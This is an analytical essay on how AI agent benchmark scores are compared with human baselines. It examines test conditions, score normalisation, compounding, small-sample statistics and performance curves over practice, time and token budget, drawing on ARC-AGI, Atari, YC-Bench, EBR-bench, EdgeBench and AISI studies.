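Even the average may understate what these people could do. They earned $115 to $150 for the session plus $5 per solved puzzle, and the session had a time limit rather than a set number of puzzles. As the forum post points out, they could earn the most by skipping any puzzle that looked hard. The median time on a test pair was 2.3 minutes.

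ARC Prize's table has the same two rows for the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, with 98% for the panel and 64.2% for the average. Here the 98% is the actual score of one of two people who tried all 100 private puzzles, so the two entries in the panel row measure different things. The 64.2% matches a figure in *H-ARC* (2024), a study of online workers, for three attempts at each puzzle. AI systems get two. The workers averaged 60.2% with two attempts and 47.8% with one. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one worker found the solution, so this study could also have been used to support a human score near 100%. With the same number of attempts, the averages for the two versions are almost equal, but the participants differed as well as the puzzles, so this doesn't show that the versions are equally hard.

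### Changing the conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions matter by giving people the same questions in four ways. The questions were about images, so this isn't an agent benchmark, but nobody seems to have run an experiment this controlled on one. In the main study, 120 participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and read the question either before or after the image. The study also tested 20 AI models on the same 960 items.

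People got 66.9% right when they glimpsed the image before knowing the question, and 81.0% when they knew the question and could take their time. On one of the ten source benchmarks, the gap was 24 points. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people under the first condition, and six did under the second.

The published human score on the V\* benchmark is 98.95%, but participants in the new study never averaged more than 60.6%. V\* asks about small details in large images, and these participants saw the images at a fixed size on the screen. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the items and fewer answer options. But fewer options should have made the questions easier, so participants most likely scored lower because they couldn't see the details.

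They also checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline and another 28 didn't say how many people took part. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Tools are also a condition, and probably the most important one for agent benchmarks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build AI agents for simulated businesses, had two people attempt each task under conditions close to the agent's. They could question the same simulated client, had a soft limit of four hours and faced the same final evaluation. They could also use Claude Code, a programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.8. The tested agent did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, which is evidence that a developer working with AI still beat that agent working alone. The result shows little about what developers can do by themselves, and using the better of two people raises the baseline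 slightly.

Published guidance asks for most of the details that matter in these cases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and any important difference between the human test and the AI test. It also asks them to justify the human summary figure if it isn't the mean or the same measure used for the model. Kang and colleagues would add how much the participants agreed with one another. Developers should also report pay, since offering $5 per puzzle may have affected ARC-AGI-2's average.

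### Where to put zero

The simplest way to compare an agent's score $A$ with a human score $H$ is the ratio $A/H$, which Mini Amusement Parks uses. Using this ratio assumes that a score of zero means no achievement, which is often wrong. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with 2.6 times the human player's net worth. But both started with $500, so Sonnet's profit was 5.0 times the player's.

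Researchers who test agents on Atari video games usually subtract the score $B$ of a player who presses buttons at random. *EVaDE* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{A-B}{H-B}.$$

The formula sets random play to 0% and the human player to 100% on every game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for 26 games and scores from a rerun of an agent called TWISTER. Four of the games show what the formula does and does not correct.

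| Game | Random | Human | TWISTER | Random ÷ human | TWISTER, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,665.5 | 8,581 | 60% | 654% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 97.8 | 1% | 814% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 17.7 | −142% | 109% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 615 | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Under the plain ratio of agent score to human score, random play reaches 60% of human performance at Krull and −142% at Pong. The Atari formula fixes this, but it divides by the difference between the random and human scores. In Boxing that difference is only 12 points, so each extra point adds more than eight percentage points to the result.

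These large values dominate the mean. Using the same reference scores, TWISTER's mean over all 26 games is 141%, which is above human level, but it falls to 92% without Boxing and Krull. The median is 44%, and the agent beats the human score on 11 of the 26 games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also object to the median, because an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing it. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. For TWISTER's 26 game scores, it is about 70%.

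These results also depend on which people set the human baseline for Atari. The reference scores come from one set of players, whom *Improving Weak World Models* calls professional, Agarwal and colleagues call average, and Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call beginners. Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records through the same formula and got a median of 4,400%. They then set 100% at the world record for each game, as *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) later did. On that scale, the median score of Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, fell from about 200% to 4.2%, and it beat the record on two of 58 games.

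That comparison puts Rainbow at a disadvantage, since record holders played for hours and Rainbow's games stopped after 30 minutes. But in the researchers' own tests, lifting the time limit raised Rainbow's median only from 2.6% to 2.8%.

### When money makes money

Neither formula allows for compounding. In a business, this year's profit pays for next year's expansion, so a small difference in skill keeps widening. Suppose an expert and an agent start with the same amount and their businesses grow at constant daily rates $h$ and $a$. After $T$ days, the agent's share of the expert's value is

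$$R=e^{-(h-a)T},\qquad\text{so}\qquad h-a=\frac{-\ln R}{T}.$$

If the agent's business always grows three percentage points a day more slowly than the expert's, it will have 22% of the expert's value after 50 days and 5% after 100, even though the agent has not become any worse in the second half.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that GPT-5's parks reached 8.80% of the human ceiling in the 50-day mode and 4.44% in the 100-day mode, and they take the fall as evidence that planning over longer horizons hurts agents. Under the assumption of constant exponential growth, the two figures give

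$$\frac{-\ln 0.0880}{50}\approx 0.049\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-\ln 0.0444}{100}\approx 0.031.$$

GPT-5's parks grew more slowly than the experts', by about 4.9 percentage points a day in the short game and 3.1 in the long one. GPT-5's final value as a share of the experts' was half as large in the long game, even though the daily gap was more than a third smaller. If the gap had stayed at 4.9 points, GPT-5 would have finished the long game with only 0.8% of the experts' value.

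The assumption is doubtful, so this doesn't show that agents cope better with long horizons. A park has a fixed area and its manager takes one action a day, so growth probably slows once there is more money than the manager can usefully spend. If value rose linearly instead, two players who kept up their pace would keep the same ratio, and a fall from 8.80% to 4.44% would be a real decline. The daily gap can also shrink simply because everyone grows more slowly when most rides are locked at the start. Park values for people and agents at several dates in each game would show which description of growth is more accurate.

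The dollar values are better evidence for the researchers' claim, because compounding can't explain why GPT-5's parks were worth less after 100 days than after 50, although the locked rides still might explain it.

### What nine runs can show

In the 50-day mode, GPT-5 scored 8.80 ± 8.49 and came first among the AI systems. In second place, with 7.83 ± 4.33, was a much smaller program that had learned the game by trial and error over as many as 100 million steps, with fixed rules for prices, stock and the placement of buildings. The paper gives the numbers after the ± as standard deviations, so they describe how much single runs varied. Each agent had nine runs, which makes the standard error of the difference between their averages

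$$\sqrt{\frac{8.49^2+4.33^2}{9}}\approx 3.2.$$

The difference is 0.97. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about three times in four, so the results don't establish which of them is better. Detecting a true gap of this size at 95% confidence would take about 370 runs of each agent. At $3.75 a game, GPT-5's runs would cost around $1,400, roughly the total cost of the paper's reported experiments. Even then, the result would hold only for the three park layouts in the test.

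The same calculation weakens the claim about horizons. GPT-5's fall from 8.80 to 4.44 is 1.4 standard errors, and none of the six language models fell by as much as two. But five of the six did fall, and the trained program fell by 3.7 standard errors, so a general decline in the ratio is likely even if no single language model's result is enough to show it.

Small samples have misled researchers. Agarwal and colleagues ran five Atari algorithms 100 times each, while most publications had used three to ten runs. They found that one algorithm, DER, may be better than another that had a higher published score. They also found that a third algorithm, CURL, had seemed to beat DER because its developers reported the best score reached during training instead of the score at the end. They estimated that a median over the 26 games needs 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. The interquartile mean needs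 fewer, but it is less suitable for business simulations because it ignores the worst quarter of runs, which are the bankruptcies.

### A dollar score without people

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has no human runs. It puts agents in charge of a simulated startup with $200,000 and eight employees for one year. The agent chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays salaries that rise with every completed job. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the amount of work at least triples, so the agent almost certainly misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures, and it sees only its last 20 turns unless it takes notes. The score is the money left at the end. Like TIS-100 Bench, YC-Bench combines an open-ended objective with a deterministic environment, since chance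 plays no part in how the company responds to the agent's actions.

Twelve models had three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, but one of Opus's runs ended at $750,000. With only three runs, that result means the standard error of Opus's average is at least $260,000, more than four times its lead over GLM-5.

For weaker models, the mean and median give very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000, about half of the starting money. Two of its three runs went bankrupt, so its median was roughly zero, and the remaining run must have ended with around $310,000, a healthy profit. The mean suggests that the company slowly shrank, which didn't happen in any of the three runs.

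Even without a human baseline, the results show that a profit is possible, so the seven models that lost money on average didn't do so because the game is impossible. Opus, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 each averaged more than $1 million, at least twice as much as the fourth-best model, and that gap is probably too large to be chance. He and colleagues also include a simple program that always takes the best-paid contract and puts everyone to work on it, without checking the client's history. An agent that beats this program has at least found a better strategy than taking the highest offer.

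The results don't show how far agents are from good management. He and colleagues describe a significant gap in frontier models, and there is certainly one between the best models and the rest. But Opus's $1.27 million would be 2.5 times the result of a manager who made $500,000 and a quarter of the result of one who made $5 million, and nobody has published a human run that would show which is more realistic. The same few people could also help check the difficulty. The researchers picked settings they considered hard but fair, and those settings would need to be reconsidered if experienced managers went bankrupt as often as Sonnet did.

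## Scores over practice, time and computing budget

YC-Bench (He et al.) scored every agent after one simulated year, with no practice beforehand. If the agents had first run several trial companies, the ranking might have been different. A performance curve shows such effects by plotting the score against a resource such as practice attempts, working hours or tokens.

Suppose an agent scores 30 after an hour on a task and gains 5 points each time its working time doubles, while a person scores 10 after an hour and gains 12 points per doubling.

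| Hours worked | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Person | 10 | 22 | 34 | 46 | 58 | 70 |

The two curves cross just after seven hours. A test stopped at four hours would show the agent ahead by 6 points, while one stopped at sixteen would show the person ahead by 8. Both results are correct, but neither shows that the curves start at different scores and rise at different rates.

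The crossing point also depends on which resource is compared. If an hour of the agent's time costs a tenth as much as an hour of the person's and both have the same budget, the person overtakes the agent only once that budget would pay for about 38 hours of human work.

In 2024, METR found that agents outscored human experts on its machine-learning research tasks, RE-Bench, when both had a short time budget, but experts led when both had a long one. Models have since become much better at these tasks. In Stanford AIMS Lab's pass-or-fail record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 45% of the time, Opus 4.5 62% and Opus 4.6 97%. Experts probably now need a longer budget to overtake agents, but these pass rates aren't broken down by time budget, so they don't show how long experts would need or whether they would still catch up at all.

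Researchers would need tasks that last several days to find a crossing at that length. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original estimates of how long a task AI can handle took people eight hours or less, and even its expanded set was nearly saturated. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

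### A board game played ten or thirty times

EBR-bench measures how much agents improve with practice. They repeatedly play the opening five days of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives three reasons for choosing this game: it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training, it needs little spatial reasoning, and it combines long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics. Each playthrough takes a person two to four hours.

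In the July launch experiments, agents played 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes. It told them to maximise their score over the last 20% of their plays, so an agent with 30 plays could use the first 24 to experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice plays 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones.

Scores for Gemini, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat over all 30 plays, far below the 20 objectives one expert player achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored somewhat higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but they started higher and didn't improve any faster with practice. Average scores alone would have shown the progress between generations, but not that none of it came from learning during the run.

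The agents' main tactical weakness was fatigue, the game's form of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula. If the 24-card deck loses one card each round anyway, plus $f$ cards to fatigue, a day lasts

$$\frac{24}{1+f}\text{ rounds.}$$

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
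| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

By this formula, avoiding one more point of fatigue per round would give the agents 3.7 extra rounds a day, compared with 1.5 for a random player. Better defence therefore helps more as a player improves, which makes the flat scores more surprising. The agents tended to pursue objectives recklessly while creatures and obstacles were still draining their decks.

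The models also experimented little with their decks. Players choose among four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Epoch AI thinks the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice plays, and in one case in all of them. Opus 4.8 tried a fifth to a quarter as many types as the older Opus 4.1.

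Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for something close to an answer key. A later version, which recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, had a larger effect. The modest gain was therefore partly due to the first guide's shortcomings, and was weaker evidence than it seemed that the agents couldn't use good advice.

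The human data was even weaker. The expert's score of 20 came from one recent play by one experienced person, and Epoch AI could only guess that newcomers would score between 0 and 8 on their first attempt. It had no measured human learning curve to compare with the agents' flat ones.

### Human players and newer models

*Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's current page for the benchmark, describes a human study run from mid-July to mid-August 2026. Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators and used results from the 13 who stayed long enough. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for scoring at least 10 and a 50% bonus for scoring at least 15. They used the same game engine as the agents and had ten plays each, with only the last two counted. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

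By then Epoch AI had also changed the headline score for both people and agents from the average over the last fifth of plays to the better of the last two. This raises scores even if play doesn't improve. If an agent's results have a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two plays averages about 1.1 objectives above the mean.

Agents scored poorly until GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which let it avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travel. Epoch AI has since banned the card and now says that frontier models perform above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

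The ban makes the comparison with people less even. The human study took place before the ban, and the top player also relied on the card, so agents now have to match the 21-objective line on the chart without the card. Retesting a few participants under the new rules would show how much this matters.

Epoch AI measures learning separately from the final score. It subtracts an agent's result in a two-play run, where the agent has to do well immediately, from its result in a ten-play run. In July these differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3. More recently, Ou wrote in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays.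 That claim seems inconsistent with Opus 5.5's gain of 5 objectives, unless the gain depended on the setting.

"Almost as much as humans" also needs some care, because Epoch AI can't run the two-play test on people who are about to play ten times. Instead, it subtracts their score on the first two plays from their score on the last two. If a participant could have completed 6 objectives at the start but completed 3 while exploring, and finished on 12, the measured gain would be 9 objectives, compared with 6 under the agents' method. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate the human figures, although it found no participant who treated the early plays as throwaways. If it does, the gap between agents and people is smaller than the published one.

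An outside audit by Generality Labs in July had suggested that the curves might also be flat because agents kept poor notes, which were full of contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors wanted Epoch AI to make agents reorganise their notes regularly, but it declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it is testing. That choice is defensible, but an agent that would learn well with help could get a low learning score because it keeps bad notes. Memory settings also affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, nearly three objectives, when the harness summarised its history earlier.

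### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), published in the same month as the original EBR-bench report, appears to show the opposite. In it, ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Every model's average score across all tasks kept rising.

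The average scores closely follow a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time worked, $S_{\max}$ is the level the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half that level, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises. With $S_{\max}=54.3$, $t_{\text{mid}}=0.83$ hours and $\beta=1.06$, the formula comes within 0.3 points of all six published averages for Claude Opus 4.8.

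| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, measured | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Opus 4.8, formula | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.4, measured | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1, measured | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 37.4 |

Opus reaches half of its final level in about 50 minutes. Extending the same curve to 24 hours gives 52.8, only 1.5 points more than at 12 hours, and the score would level off not far above half of the available marks. ByteDance Seed cautions that $S_{\max}$ describes the range it measured and isn't an absolute limit. The table also shows GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 shrinking from 3.7 points to 1.9, which a single score from the start or end of that period would not show.

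ByteDance Seed offers an explanation for the shape. Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has so far. If finished parts of a task help the agent with the remaining parts, progress should depend on both how much is finished and how much is left:

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t}=\beta x(1-x).$$

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow at the end because little remains. The logarithm comes from a further assumption that the searching needed grows exponentially with difficulty.

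The data is much stronger evidence for an S-shape than for this particular theory. Three other S-shaped formulas had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid, while a straight line on the logarithmic scale had an error of 0.717. The curve is also smooth only on average. On single tasks, agents' scores often stalled for hours and then jumped. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, but only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

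ByteDance Seed reports an average of 57.2 hours of recorded expert effort per task, with a maximum of 320. These figures suggest that the tasks are substantial, but they have no scores attached, so they aren't a human baseline in the sense used for the other benchmarks. They don't show whether an expert would have scored 30 or 90 after twelve hours, so the agents' curves can't be compared with a human one. They also don't mean that agents do 57 hours of expert work in 12, since the best agent averaged 51.3 out of 100.

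### Why one curve was flat and the other rose

Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. Part of it arises because EBR-bench's launch chart shows the score on each play, while EdgeBench records the best score so far, which can never fall. If an agent learned nothing and its scores on the board game had a standard deviation of two objectives, its best score after ten plays would still be about three objectives above its average.

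ByteDance Seed checked for this kind of luck on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run by Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from nothing. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the best of the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience raised the score by 6.9 points more than repeated tries did.

However, that experience included the agent's earlier work. An agent in a continuous run continues from its half-finished program or proof, while a player of Earthborne Rangers starts each game from the beginning, with only notes and whatever remains in the model's context. The 6.9 points could therefore come from learning or from having more of the work done. Deleting the agent's work every two hours but letting it keep its notes would separate these two effects, and would also make EdgeBench much more like EBR-bench.

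Feedback is another likely reason. EdgeBench agents can run their own tests and submit work to a separate program that returns scores or diagnoses. In the gravitational-wave task, the agent saw from its component scores that its estimate of the source's motion was the main problem, and it made its largest gain after concentrating on that. EBR-bench agents have to discover for themselves which 21 accomplishments count. Their gains from the strategy guide fit this explanation, but the guide supplied tactics as well as information about the objectives. Giving agents only the list of objectives would be a better test.

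Familiarity with the tasks probably matters too. The games on ByteDance Seed's project page (2026) include NetHack and Wesnoth, which people have discussed online for decades, and the software tasks use skills that developers train models on heavily. ByteDance Seed tried to limit the effect of prior knowledge by choosing 18 tasks on which models started with similar scores. On these tasks, the gain over the first two hours grew about eightfold between models released in September 2025 and those released in April 2026. This comparison only partly controls for prior knowledge, because two models with the same first score may still know different amounts about the tools and methods needed later.

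The length of the attempt seems less important by itself. Epoch AI also tried 18 plays instead of 10 but dropped the longer runs because they made little difference. Extra time helps most when the agent can tell what went wrong and build on its earlier work. The recent gains on EBR-bench show that better models can also score higher with the same ten plays.

### Larger token budgets

Evaluators can also trace a curve by letting an agent use more tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with several generations of models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a score still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

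Agents solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute job takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

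A small token budget can therefore make forecasts underestimate both how long a task AI can handle and how quickly that length is growing. The best models had an 80% chance of success on cybersecurity tasks that take people about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

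The benefit of using more tokens varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI technical paper, compared usual token budgets with much larger ones for six models. The table gives the average gains.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
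| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came before the upper end of the usual range. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stopped rising within a budget of 16,000 tokens.

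These curves count an agent's best answer, as EdgeBench's do. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers and gave credit if any was right. In half of the runs, the agent also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A customer who doesn't know the answer can't provide such feedback or pick out the correct attempt, so the curves probably overstate how much extra tokens would help in ordinary use. They should overstate it less for software, where a customer can often run tests.

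The point where a curve levels off is also easy to misread, because models can stop improving for different reasons. On *The Last Ones*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview both stopped improving before they had used all 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos was already completing most of the 32 steps. A single score would have ranked the two models correctly, but a developer couldn't have learned from it that paying for more tokens was unlikely to help either one.
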